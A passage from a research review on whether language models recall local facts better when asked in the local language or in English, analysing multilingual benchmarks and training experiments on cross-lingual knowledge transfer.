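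The strongest evidence for asking in the local language comes from MultiLoKo, which has 500 questions for each of 31 languages. The questions are based on passages from the 6,000 most visited pages of each language's Wikipedia, after annotators removed topics that were well known around the world.

The table covers the half of the questions that the researchers released. Accuracy is averaged over all 31 languages, with each set of questions in its original language. The ± figures are two standard errors, calculated across languages.

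| Model | Type | Accuracy | Mother tongue effect (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Chat | 34.4% | 6.1 ± 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Base | 34.3% | 6.4 ± 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 34.0% | 3.1 ± 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Chat | 27.7% | 4.0 ± 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 26.9% | 2.7 ± 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat | 26.9% | 24.2 ± 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 21.7% | 0.5 ± 1.6 |
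| Mixtral 8x22B | Base | 21.6% | −2.2 ± 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Base | 19.7% | 2.5 ± 2.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Chat | 10.1% | −5.4 ± 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Chat | 2.5% | −1.5 ± 1.0 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash answered roughly 34% of the local questions correctly when asked in the local language and 28% when asked in English. GPT-4o also did better in the local language, but by about half as much.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 24-point difference is by far the largest, but it comes from the format of the answers. The prompt asked for only a name, number or date, and the scoring program accepted only an exact match with a reference answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation. If the reference answer is "1998", a reply such as "The station opened in 1998" scores nothing. In English, Claude kept replying in a form that the program could not match. It scored 4.8% on the questions originally written in English and did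 equally badly on the translated ones. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore left Claude out of their analysis of transfer between languages.

A milder version of this problem could have inflated the figures for Gemini and GPT-4o, because chat models broke the format most often in English. But it cannot explain the whole effect. Base models, which have not yet been trained for conversation, followed the format well, and the base version of Llama 3.1 405B still had an effect of 6.4 points, compared with 4.0 for the chat version.

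The weaker models gained little or nothing from the local language, and the average effect without Claude was only 1.6 points. The effect also varied widely between languages, from about −10 to +16 points for Gemini. Where asking in English worked as well or better, the models were usually very poor at the local language. Hindi was an exception, because models handled it reasonably well but still did better on the Indian questions in English. Bengali ranked 26th of the 31 languages by score when the questions were in the original languages, but 4th when they were in English. Russian fell from 7th to 21st.

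Even when a model is more accurate in one language on average, it can answer some questions correctly only in the other. Of the questions Gemini answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, it answered only 46% correctly in both. Combined with its average scores, this means that out of 100 local questions, it got about 20 right in both languages, 14 only in the local language and 8 only in English.

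Hupkes and Bogoychev compared each local language only with English. They did not ask the Urdu questions in Hindi, for example, so their results cannot show that Urdu was the best language to ask them in.

*CulturALL* (2026) found a similar advantage on practical tasks set in particular cultures. The score on English translations of the prompts was 36.4%, about 8% lower than on the originals. Some of that loss may come from the translation, which can drop details a model needs to tell what the task is about.

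### Where English did better

Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, using the benchmark XNationQA. It covers 1,760 leaders, wars, national parks and UNESCO sites from nine countries. For each one, they wrote four versions of a question with four answer options and translated them into seven languages, for a total of 49,280 questions.

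In one of Tanwar and colleagues' examples, a model placed Gaudí's works in Barcelona when asked in English but on the island of La Gomera when asked in Spanish. When asked where the Tablas de Daimiel national park is, the same model correctly chose Ciudad Real in Spanish but chose Granada in English.

They conclude that models often answer questions about a country more accurately in English than in the country's main language. This conclusion is better supported for some languages than for others. The table shows GPT-4's published scores for all nine countries combined, averaged over the four topics.

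| Question language | GPT-4's accuracy | Points below English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 82.4% | |
| Spanish | 80.8% | 1.7 |
| German | 80.6% | 1.8 |
| Russian | 76.3% | 6.1 |
| Hindi | 69.0% | 13.4 |
| Japanese | 68.8% | 13.7 |
| Chinese | 62.1% | 20.4 |

Asking in a country's own language would have to add about 20 points to accuracy for Chinese to beat English on questions about China, but only 2 points for Spanish to beat English on questions about Spanish-speaking countries. English therefore plausibly did better than the local language on questions about China, Japan and India, while either language could have done better for Spain, Mexico and Germany. The remaining countries include the United States and the United Kingdom, where English is the local language.

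A model that picked one of the four options at random would get about 25% right, but LLaMA-2-7B got 3.8% on monuments in Hindi and Mixtral-8x7B got 9.3% on leaders. These models must often have failed to give a usable choice, so scores this low don't measure their knowledge. Someone asking in Hindi would still get a useless answer, but a better prompt might fix the problem without adding to the model's knowledge of India.

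A formatting failure may also have lowered Llama-3-8B's English score on monuments, which was 59%, compared with 88% in Spanish and 89% in German. No other model showed a similar pattern, so this explanation is more likely than better knowledge in German.

### Nine languages for the same people

In *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues (2026) chose 231 people for each of nine languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Polish and Russian), or 2,079 in total. They asked 12 open-weight models, in all nine languages rather than just English and the local one, for each person's birthplace, date of birth, citizenship and occupation.

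A person counted as a Polish speaker, for example, if Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, listed Polish as a language they spoke or wrote. Iferroudjene and colleagues matched the groups for fame by counting how many editions of Wikipedia had an article about each person.

They found that Italian gave the best birthplace scores for every group, including the Italian speakers, so their claim that the matching language was never the best one for any group cannot be entirely right. Italian's success may come from the wording of the prompt. The English prompt and most of the others asked for a city, but the Italian prompt asked for the person's "paese", which can mean a town or a country. The scoring gave 80% credit for a place in the right country, so a model could name the country instead of the town and still score well.

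Even so, these results count against a general rule of asking about people in their own language. English and German gave the best scores for citizenship, and Arabic gave the worst scores on every kind of question, even when the questions were about Arabic speakers.

To find out how much the question language mattered, Iferroudjene and colleagues calculated eta-squared (η²):

η² = variation explained by one factor / total variation

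The results form a table of 81 cells, one for each combination of nine question languages and nine groups of people. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between each cell and the overall average. Replacing every cell with the average for its question language and repeating the sum gives the part that question language explains. η² for question language is this part divided by the total, so it would be 100% if all the cells for each question language had the same score.

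| Topic | Question language | Person's language | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupation | 91.1% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Birthplace | 62.7% | 26.8% | 10.5% |
| Citizenship | 41.5% | 50.6% | 7.9% |
| Date of birth | 27.5% | 45.3% | 27.2% |

The language of the question explained most of the variation for occupation and birthplace, while the group of people mattered more for citizenship and date of birth. The date results are little help in choosing a language, because only about 1% of those answers were exactly right.

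A match effect would show up in the remainder, since it depends on the pairing of question language and group of people. But a small remainder does not rule out a useful match effect, because only 9 of the 81 cells are matches. Suppose the averages for the nine question languages have a standard deviation of 10 points and every match adds 5 points. Question language would then explain about 98% of the variation and matching only 2%, even though 5 extra points would be a useful gain.

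The figure for occupation also depends on BLEURT, a program that rates how similar two texts are in meaning. If BLEURT rates correct answers lower in Arabic than in English, the difference counts as an effect of question language even if the models knew the occupations equally well in both languages.

### Official statistics in Nigerian languages

NaijaFacts tests models in languages with much less text online. The table gives the average accuracy of its eight models for each combination of language and country.

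| Question language | Nigeria | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 20.1% | 50.2% | 49.2% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 17.5% | 44.2% | 44.9% |
| Hausa | 15.1% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| Igbo | 13.2% | 33.5% | 34.2% |
| Yorùbá | 11.2% | 26.6% | 27.5% |

English was the best language to ask in for all three countries, and the other languages ranked in the same order each time. Clumsy translation into the Nigerian languages probably does not explain the results on Nigeria, because native speakers wrote those questions in those languages first and then translated them into English.

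The averages hide large differences between models. Mistral Large 3 answered 17 of the 100 questions about Nigeria correctly in English but only 2 in Yorùbá. GPT-5.6 got 28 right in English, 29 in Hausa, 31 in Igbo and 22 in Yorùbá. Its three extra correct answers in Igbo could easily be luck, but the best models sometimes lose little outside English. On the British and American questions, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 lost at most 6 points on average in the Nigerian languages, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost between 28 and 32.

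Afolabi and colleagues also tried asking in a Nigerian language and requesting the answer in English. This changed average accuracy by less than 2 points in every language. But the models got almost twice as many answers right when the question itself was in English, so they must often have trouble with understanding the Yorùbá question or recalling the answer from it, rather than with writing the answer. Afolabi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a model does not know a fact if it fails on the question in Yorùbá.

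### The same results on three scales

Models lose fewer points on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the United States when asked in Yorùbá instead of English. The smaller loss could reflect a benefit from matching the language to the country, though the size of the loss depends on how it is measured.

| Scale | Change for Nigeria | Change for the United States | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
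| Percentage points | −8.9 | −23.6 | 14.7 points in favour of matching |
| Log-odds | −0.69 | −1.02 | 0.33 in favour of matching |
| Ratio | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 / 0.53 = 1.05 |

The ratio is accuracy in Yorùbá divided by accuracy in English. As the similar proportional losses mentioned earlier suggest, this ratio is almost the same whether or not the language matches the country the question is about.

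The comparisons in the last column include the match effect twice, because Yorùbá matches Nigeria and English matches the United States. The match effect as this report has defined it so far is half the difference shown there, or 7.4 points (0.17 in log-odds). In the additive model used for the statistical tests, English has a general advantage of 16.3 points over Yorùbá. On questions about Nigeria, the match effect reduces that advantage by 7.4 points, to 8.9.

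Percentage points are useful for estimating how many more correct answers to expect. They are less suitable for deciding whether matching the question's language to the country helps, because a model that gets only 20% right in English cannot lose 24 points. A ratio makes more sense if a language barrier blocks a fixed share of what a model knows. Afolabi and colleagues make a similar argument when they write that language "cannot subtract knowledge the model lacks".

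The other Nigerian languages fit the ratio explanation well. The same comparison with the United States gives 1.07 for Hausa, 0.98 for Igbo and 0.99 for Pidgin, so matching the language to the country has no consistent benefit. The Yorùbá log-odds result of 0.33 is also uncertain. Its standard error is about 0.18 in a rough calculation that treats the 800 answers behind each cell as independent, so it falls just short of significance. I would therefore not count NaijaFacts as evidence for a match effect, even though the calculation in percentage points gives a positive effect.

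A change of scale cannot remove every match effect. If a model does better in Chinese on questions about China but better in English on questions about the United States, the pattern remains on all three scales, because they all put any two accuracies in the same order.

### Separating language skill from local knowledge

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of reversal in about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked two sets of multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. The neutral set required no knowledge of a particular culture. The local set came mostly from regional exams, and native speakers kept only the questions specific to their culture.

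Because one set might simply be harder than the other, Zhang and colleagues did not compare raw accuracies. They used the Rasch model, a standard way of scoring exams:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In this analysis, each question has the same difficulty in both languages, and each model has a separate ability for every combination of language and question set. On neutral questions, the average ability was 0.79 log-odds lower in the local language than in English. With that difference, a model that has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English has a 31% chance in the local language.

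The table groups the languages by how much text and other data they have, starting with the least. A negative number means English did better.

| Languages | Neutral questions | Local questions | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

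The difference in the last column is a match effect, and it needs no halving because the neutral questions match neither language. It was positive in 98% of model-language combinations, with no clear trend across groups. The general penalty for leaving English, however, was smaller for languages with more data. In Telugu and Nepali this penalty was larger than the match effect, so models still answered local questions more accurately in English. In Chinese and French it was smaller, so they answered those questions more accurately in the local language.

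On neutral questions, English was ahead of Chinese by 0.44 and of French by 0.37, but on local questions it was behind them by 0.48 and 0.42. This reversal therefore does not depend on the scale. For most of the other languages, English was ahead or about level on both sets.

Translation probably exaggerates these match effects. The neutral questions come from an English test that others had translated into the local languages. The local questions were written in the local languages, and Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to translate them into English. If translation makes questions a little harder, models will do relatively better in English on the neutral set and in the local language on the local set, which is the same pattern a match effect would produce. Native speakers removed poor translations of the local questions, but even a good translation can lose some of the original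 meaning.

Romanou and colleagues' exam questions avoid much of this problem because both the regional and the neutral questions were originally in the local language. This makes the match effects of about 6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3-8B more convincing. Only Gemini did better on local questions in the original language, as expected if the two models gain about the same from a match but differ in how well they handle languages other than English.

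Yeom and colleagues found a similar pattern in comparisons not limited to English. On topics tied to France, accuracy was 25 points higher when both the question and the answer were in French than when neither was. The raw advantage was smaller for Chinese and Japanese topics. After adjusting for the models' general ability in each language, Yeom and colleagues estimated that matching the language to the topic added about 10 points for those two, and it helped in all ten models.

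Zhang and colleagues also found that models built in China, the United Arab Emirates and France had larger match effects in Chinese, Arabic and French, respectively, than other models did. The best language to ask in may therefore differ between two models with similar overall scores.

### Which facts the researchers chose

Which language gives the most accurate answers can depend on which facts are tested. Hupkes and Bogoychev started from each language's own Wikipedia and removed globally famous topics, so many of their facts are probably rare in English text. Tanwar and colleagues took the leaders, wars and parks in their questions from lists on English Wikipedia, so every item has at least some coverage in English.

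Iferroudjene and colleagues included only people with articles in at least nine editions of Wikipedia. They also required the answers to have names in all nine languages, which would exclude someone born in a village that has no entry in Hindi. Matching the groups for fame makes them comparable, but the results may not apply to a novelist whom only Polish readers know. The sample also includes no living people, such as the politicians and actors that users often ask about.

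Their way of assigning languages may also have hidden some benefit from matching. A person could belong to the Hindi group by speaking Hindi, even if most of the text about that person was in English. A Hindi question would then count as a match, though the model's training text about that person may have been mostly in English.

Most of the Nigerian answers in NaijaFacts come from one English survey report. A model that had memorised the report's tables could answer most of the questions, so the benchmark is closer to a test of one document than of 100 separate facts. English would probably do well on it even if local languages were better for other facts about Nigeria.

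Statistics are also unusually hard for models. Afolabi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 about all 54 African countries in English, and it got 26.0% of the statistical questions right, 95.8% of those on culture and 97.7% of those on politics. Asking in a local language could therefore raise the culture score by only about 4 points. But the cultural and political questions cover well-known facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, so they are little help in judging which language is best for asking, for example, what people eat at a village wedding.

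The advantage of asking in the local language does not always grow as facts become less famous. Hupkes and Bogoychev held back half of their questions, and this half comes from less visited Wikipedia pages than the rest. Models scored 21% on average on the held-back questions and 24% on the others, but the average mother tongue effect was almost the same (1.56 points and 1.61 points). All of the less visited pages were among the 6,000 most visited in their language, so the test did not cover facts that are obscure even to local readers.

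## How training leaves facts tied to one language

The match effect could come from the way models learn facts. Most text about a place is in the local language, and a model is more likely to recall a fact the more often it appears in the training data. But repeating a fact in one language does little to help the model recall it in another. For example, a Persian poet's birthplace might appear thousands of times in a model's Persian training text and only a few dozen times in its English text, so the model would recall it when asked in Persian but not when asked in English.

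The evidence for the first two steps is strong. The third step held almost completely in small models trained to test it, but larger models carry many facts from one language to another.

### Local facts appear mostly in local text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) counted how often the subjects of 500 facts appear in the English and Persian text they used to train models. Some subjects, such as Albert Einstein, are known worldwide, while others are specific to Iran or the wider Persian-speaking world.

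| Subjects | Median mentions in English text | Median mentions in Persian text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known worldwide (324) | 196,000 | 35,000 |
| Persian-related (113) | 284 | 40,000 |

Persian-related subjects were about as common as the other subjects in the Persian training text. In the English text, they were about 690 times rarer than the others, and 36% of them appeared fewer than 100 times. The amount of training text doesn't explain their rarity in English, because the models trained on about three times as much English as Persian.

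The contrast is probably smaller for Persian topics in general, because Oji and colleagues dropped both subjects with little coverage in Persian and a few very common ones, including Iran itself, which appears constantly in English text.

Image captions follow a similar pattern. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined captions that mention everyday things such as roads, houses and flags. English captions over-represented the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and Japan was the most common country in Japanese captions.

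### More exposures, better recall

The correlation of 0.93 between document counts and correct answers in OLMo-7B covers all 12 languages together. Liu and colleagues also used the count alone to predict which facts the model would get right in each language, setting a cut-off for each language and predicting a correct answer for every fact above it. These predictions were correct for 84% of facts in Greek but only 60% in Spanish. They were least accurate for Spanish, Catalan, French and Turkish, which all use the Latin alphabet. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model gets many rare facts right in these languages with help from similar English words. The counts are also less reliable for these languages, because many names are spelled the same in English.

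A correlation like this can't show that repetition causes recall, because often-mentioned subjects also tend to be famous and have many related facts to draw on. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided this problem by inventing facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks", and adding them to the training text a chosen number of times. In a model trained only on English, accuracy on four-option questions rose from 34% to 96%. Most of the improvement came within the first 300 exposures, and accuracy levelled off at about 1,000.

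Given this curve, the associative gap should be largest for facts that are common in one language and rare in the other. A fact that is common in both languages falls on the flat part of the curve in both, so the question language should make little difference. The mention counts above don't directly show where a fact falls on the curve, though, because most sentences that mention a poet don't say where the poet was born.

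### Removing a subject from the Persian text

When a model trained on two languages answers correctly in Persian, it could have learned the fact from either language. Oji and colleagues told these possibilities apart by deleting the Persian source. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text and code, then continued its training on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web text. They mixed in some of the original English and code so that the model would not forget what it had learned.

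They prepared several versions of the Persian text:

- *Co-occurrence removal* deletes every sentence that mentions both a fact's subject and its answer, such as Einstein and physics. This took out 0.61% of the text.
- *Subject removal* deletes every sentence that names the subject at all, which took out 8.50%.
- *Subject replacement* swaps each sentence that names the subject for a neutral one, which keeps the name but reveals nothing about the fact.
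- *Random removal* is the control. It deletes 7.79% of the text but keeps every sentence that names a subject or an answer.

Each question had five options. Oji and colleagues put each option into a Persian sentence and counted the one to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The hard options resembled the right answer, so the wrong birthplaces for an Iranian were other major Iranian cities. The easy options were drawn at random from the answers to other questions of the same type, so the right answer might be the only Iranian city on the list.

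| Training text | Accuracy in Persian, hard options | Accuracy in Persian, easy options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English only | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| English, then all the Persian text | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| English, then Persian after random removal | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| English, then Persian after co-occurrence removal | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| English, then Persian after subject removal | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| English, then Persian after subject replacement | 28.0% | 35.2% |

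Random removal barely changed accuracy, so the other drops come from losing information about the subjects rather than from having less text. Co-occurrence removal lowered accuracy much less than subject removal. Oji and colleagues think this is because a document can name a person in one sentence and give the relevant fact in the next, so deleting single sentences leaves much of the information in place.

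The English-only model scored 26.0%, which is a better baseline than the 20% expected from guessing. With hard options, the full Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points over that baseline. When the subject was removed from the text, accuracy rose by only 6.4 points, even though the model had the same English training.

Training on English first still helped somewhat. A model trained only on the Persian text scored 35.0% with hard options, compared with 46.6% for the model trained on English first. Some English facts may have carried over, or the earlier training may have helped the model learn from Persian faster.

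Oji and colleagues' results don't show whether seeing a name in uninformative sentences does harm, because the comparison is too sensitive to the wording of the test items. The model trained after subject replacement scored low when the items were statements, but it did slightly better than the model trained after subject removal when they were questions.

### Known in English, asked in Persian

To measure transfer more directly, Oji and colleagues took the facts a model got right in English and counted how many it also got right in Persian.

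| Model and options | Facts known worldwide | Persian-related facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After subject removal, hard options | 41.5% | 25.0% |
| English only, hard options | 27.4% | 29.2% |
| After subject removal, easy options | 48.7% | 55.2% |
| English only, easy options | 31.8% | 44.2% |

Fewer of the Persian-related facts than of the other facts carried over when the answer options were hard, but the order reversed when they were easy. The English-only model, which had no Persian training, scored about the same on both groups with hard options but about 12 points higher on the Persian-related facts with easy ones. The reversal therefore seems to come from the options. A Persian name suggests an Iranian city, which may be enough to pick the right answer when the options are easy.

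The 25.0% is much weaker evidence than it appears. With hard options, the model got only 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts (21.1%) right in English, about what it would get by guessing. The 25.0% is 6 of those 24, and the English-only model got 7. Many of the 24 were probably lucky guesses, so the model had very little English knowledge to transfer. With so few facts, the difference between 25.0% and 41.5% is also not statistically significant (*p* of about 0.12). The result mainly supports the first two steps of the explanation, since the model seems not to have learned these facts from English.

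Very common subjects are better evidence for the third step. For subjects with between one million and ten million mentions in English, the model trained after subject removal correctly answered in Persian 51% of the facts it got right in English, compared with 82% for the model trained on all the Persian text. So even millions of English mentions did not make up for the missing Persian ones.

### How much a foreign exposure is worth

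Gaber and colleagues measured the third step with 2,048 invented facts. They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of text in two languages. The facts were divided into 16 groups, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 appearances in each language. They appeared in short, varied passages such as advertisements and forum replies, and the test questions never appeared in training.

They then fitted a regression to the results. For questions in language A:

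accuracy = α + β_A × *N*_A + β_B × *N*_B + error

*N*_A and *N*_B are the numbers of times the model met the fact in each language, and α is the accuracy predicted with no exposures. β_A is the accuracy gained from each exposure in language A, and β_B is the accuracy gained from each exposure in language B. The *equivalence score* compares the two:

equivalence score = 100 × β_B / β_A

A score of 100% means an exposure in the other language helps as much as one in the question language, and 0% means it doesn't help at all. Gaber and colleagues calculate the score in both directions and average them.

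According to the regression for the English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, 1,000 exposures to a fact in English raise accuracy on English questions by 49 percentage points, while 1,000 exposures in Arabic raise it by about 0.3. Averaged over both directions, the equivalence score was 0.9%, with a 95% interval from −5.5% to 7.4%. The score was 1.9% for an English–Russian model of the same size and 5.9% for an English–Arabic model with 7 billion parameters.

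Gaber and colleagues take the 7-billion-parameter result as a sign that larger models separate languages slightly less, but this is uncertain. They trained each model only once, and they warn against reading anything into differences of a few points. A second method they tried, which accounts for the learning curve levelling off, gave the larger model the lower score (0.09% against 0.15%).

The choice of method matters even more for higher scores. Suppose a foreign exposure is worth a tenth of a native one, and accuracy rises with the logarithm of the total. With the exposure counts that Gaber and colleagues used, the regression would then give a score of about 41%, not 10%. A thousand foreign exposures would equal a hundred native ones, and because the curve rises steeply at first, a hundred exposures already produce much of the possible improvement. The equivalence score is therefore good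 for ranking training methods but overstates how much a foreign exposure is worth. This overstatement makes the scores near zero more convincing evidence that there was almost no transfer.

The test was demanding. Gaber and colleagues respelled the invented names in each script, so a model had to work out that a made-up Arabic word and a made-up English word referred to the same spice. They also kept translations of the same document out of the two halves of the training text. Real training data has famous names, numbers and translated pages that help connect languages. However, a second set of facts about people with common first and last names gave a similar English–Arabic score (1.3%), so unfamiliar names don't fully explain the low scores.

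### Two copies of English

Arabic and English differ in many ways, including script, grammar and vocabulary, so these results can't show which difference matters. Gaber and colleagues therefore trained models on two "languages" that were both English.

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each with an ID number. For each token it learns an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model (960 numbers in the smaller model here). Gaber and colleagues gave every token a second ID and used the second set of IDs for half of the text. The word "spice" might be token 500 in one copy of English and token 66,036 in the other. The two copies had the same grammar and meanings, but the model had no information that the two tokens were the same word.

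Almost nothing carried over. The equivalence score was −2.6% for the smaller model and −1.5% for the larger one, and these negative values are noise around zero. The score was still about zero (−0.1%) when both copies contained the same documents, apart from the invented facts.

The models had learned two separate copies of English. In the smaller model, words had similar relationships to one another in both copies, but a word's embedding in one copy was unrelated to its embedding in the other.

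Gaber and colleagues then made the two tokens in each matching pair share part of their embeddings, so that any change to that part during training applied to both.

| Link between matching tokens | Score, invented names | Score, common human names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2.6% | −8.3% |
| 20% of the embedding shared | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| 50% shared | 82.7% | 57.9% |
| 90% shared | 95.8% | 87.8% |
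| Identical at the start, then free to change | 78.6% | 59.4% |

The score jumps between 20% and 50%. They tested nothing in between, so the change could be sudden or gradual within that range.

In the last row, matching tokens began with identical embeddings that could change separately during training. The model scored about 20 points lower than one whose embeddings were almost completely shared, even though the matching embeddings still had a similarity of 0.94 after training, where 1 means identical. A small drift was therefore enough to lose a noticeable part of the transfer.

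Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, independently ran similar experiments with up to eight copies of English and models of up to about one billion parameters. They measured how well the models predicted ordinary text rather than whether they recalled particular facts. One model with eight copies needed five times as many training steps as a normal model to predict text equally well. When matching tokens began with identical embeddings, the extra steps were no longer needed, whereas Gaber and colleagues found only a partial recovery. One possible reason for the difference is that predicting ordinary text depends mostly on common words and grammar, and a small drift between copies may matter more for a fact that appears only 20 times in training.

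Howe and Wingate also found that learning to translate did not solve the problem. They added training examples that gave the same passage in two copies, and the models soon translated almost perfectly. When there were only two copies, these examples did not improve prediction of ordinary text, even in the largest model. A model can therefore be good at translating between two languages and still learn much of their content separately.

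Separate tokens are enough to keep facts tied to one language, but they are probably not the only reason facts don't transfer between Arabic and English. When Gaber and colleagues linked Arabic words to their English translations and shared 50% of the embeddings, the score was only 1.7%, compared with 82.7% for the two copies of English. Replacing the Arabic words with English ones raised it only to 12.6%. Some of the shortfall may come from poor matches in the dictionary, and some from differences in grammar and meaning that a dictionary can't remove.

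### When the language is a clue to the answer

The uneven spread of facts between languages may itself hinder transfer. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained very small models, typically with about two million parameters, on sentences in two invented languages. The sentences said where and when made-up people were born and died. The names, cities and years had the same tokens in both languages, and only the words around them differed.

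Every model learned to answer almost perfectly in the language in which a fact appeared during training, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Blum and colleagues identify two conditions that make transfer between languages fail. One is that the language helps predict the answer, as when Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does. The other is that the language is easy to recognise, for example from its alphabet.

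They tested the first condition by adding new facts to the training text in two ways. One version evened out how often each city and year appeared in the two languages, and the other widened the existing differences. Accuracy across languages was consistently lower with the wider differences, although neither version added any facts stated in both languages.

To test the second condition, the researchers had the models read text letter by letter, which makes a language harder to recognise than whole words do. Accuracy across languages was highest when both languages were in lower case, and lower when one was in capitals, which gave the models an easy way to tell them apart.

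Facts seem to become tied to one language because of the order in which models learn. Early in training, before a model has learned where any individual was born, it can improve its guesses by noticing which language a text is in. If it learns to separate the languages at that stage, it tends to store later facts separately. Blum and colleagues measured how similar a model's internal activity was when it processed the same fact in both languages. Models with more similar activity were more accurate across languages (a correlation of 0.97).

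Local facts appear mostly in text written in the local language, so a model benefits from using a text's language to predict which facts it contains. Relying on language this way makes the model less likely to share facts between languages. It would also lead the model to assume that a question is about a country where the question's language is spoken. These default-country guesses and a real lack of transfer may therefore both result from the same training.

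The two groups of experiments suggest different causes, and both can be right. Facts did not transfer in the two-copies experiment even though both copies covered the same range of subjects, so transfer can fail without an uneven spread of subjects. Blum and colleagues found that some facts still did not transfer when names and answers had the same tokens in both languages, so sharing those tokens does not guarantee transfer. Real languages such as English and Persian differ in both the subjects their texts cover and the tokens they use for names and answers.

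Blum and colleagues also tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The more tokens a language shared with English, the more consistent a model's answers were across the two languages (an average correlation of 0.69). This agrees with the experiments, but languages that share tokens with English also tend to be related to it or to have more training text.

### Larger models and longer training

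Most of these experiments used only a few pairs of languages and models far smaller than current chatbots. Many of the models were also trained on relatively little text. The 360-million-parameter models in the invented-fact experiments, for example, were trained on about 7 billion tokens, compared with about 1.7 trillion for OLMo-7B.

Longer training might matter, because models connect languages only gradually. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) followed a model with 1.7 billion parameters as it trained on nine languages. At first the model "translated" words by copying them, which works only if both languages spell a word the same way. Later it learned to translate words with no overlap in spelling. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found a similar change in BLOOM, an open multilingual model. An early version had a separate internal detector for the main verb of an English sentence,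 and many such single-language detectors later merged into ones that worked across languages. But that study looked at grammar, and a model could share grammar between languages while still storing facts separately.

In OLMo-7B, transfer of facts also started early. Liu and colleagues looked at facts that the model got right in a language even though their document count was below the cut-off. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model recalled more than 60% of these facts after 20,000 of its 400,000 training steps, and improved little afterwards. In Spanish, it kept improving for much longer. Results in Ukrainian closely followed those in Russian, which suggests that facts can also pass between two languages without going through English.

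Some of this apparent transfer may be guessing, because the facts were concentrated in categories with few possible answers, such as continents and religions. The facts were also not all rare, since the cut-off in Arabic was 3,485 documents.

*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the near-zero scores do not apply to current large models. The study tested 20 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, on ECLeKTic's questions, which come from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. Accuracy was often slightly lower in other languages than in the article's language. When the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly in the article's language, it also answered correctly in the other languages 61% of the time.

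The corresponding figure for GPT-OSS-20B was 53.5%. Bajpai and colleagues argue that the larger model did better in other languages because it knew more of the facts reliably in the source language, not because its size improved transfer. They asked each question ten times in every language and fitted a line relating a model's success rate in the source language to its success rate in the others. The slope was about 0.82 for both models, so a fact that either model always got right in the source language would come out right about 82% of the time in the others.

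A slope of 0.82 and an equivalence score of 0.9% differ so much partly because they measure different things. Gaber and colleagues controlled every exposure, while a topic with a Wikipedia article in only one language can still appear in other text in many languages. The large models also trained on far more text, including names and translated pages that link languages. Many of them write out their reasoning before answering, so they could translate the question into the source language and recall the fact there. They would then answer correctly even if training had left the fact tied to one language.

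Gaber and colleagues' method could show how much of the difference comes from scale, but only by adding invented facts to the training of a much larger model. Each of their 7-billion-parameter runs already took 12,000 to 15,000 hours of processor time on some of the fastest chips available.

A larger model could also narrow the associative gap without better transfer, by learning the same fact separately in each language. If it needs fewer exposures to learn a fact, a few hundred English mentions of a Persian poet may be enough for it to answer correctly in English as well as Persian.

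## What goes wrong when a known fact is asked for in another language

A model that answers a question correctly in one language can fail when someone asks it in another. The translation of the question may be poor, or the model may not recognise the person or place in it. The model may also fail to retrieve the fact or to put the answer into the language of the question. Researchers have found failures of each kind. A model may also get every step right on one try and go wrong on the next, because it chooses its words partly at random.

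### Facts from a single edition of Wikipedia

To study these failures, researchers need facts that a model probably learned in only one language. For ECLeKTic, Goldman and colleagues sampled 100 articles from each of 12 editions of Wikipedia, choosing ones with at least 100 views in 2023 and no counterpart in the other 11. They used Gemini to write a question from the opening sentences of each article. Human annotators removed questions that asked about general knowledge or made no sense without the article, and added details that readers of a translation would need. For example, a Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor" had to specify the Israeli version. The final dataset has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

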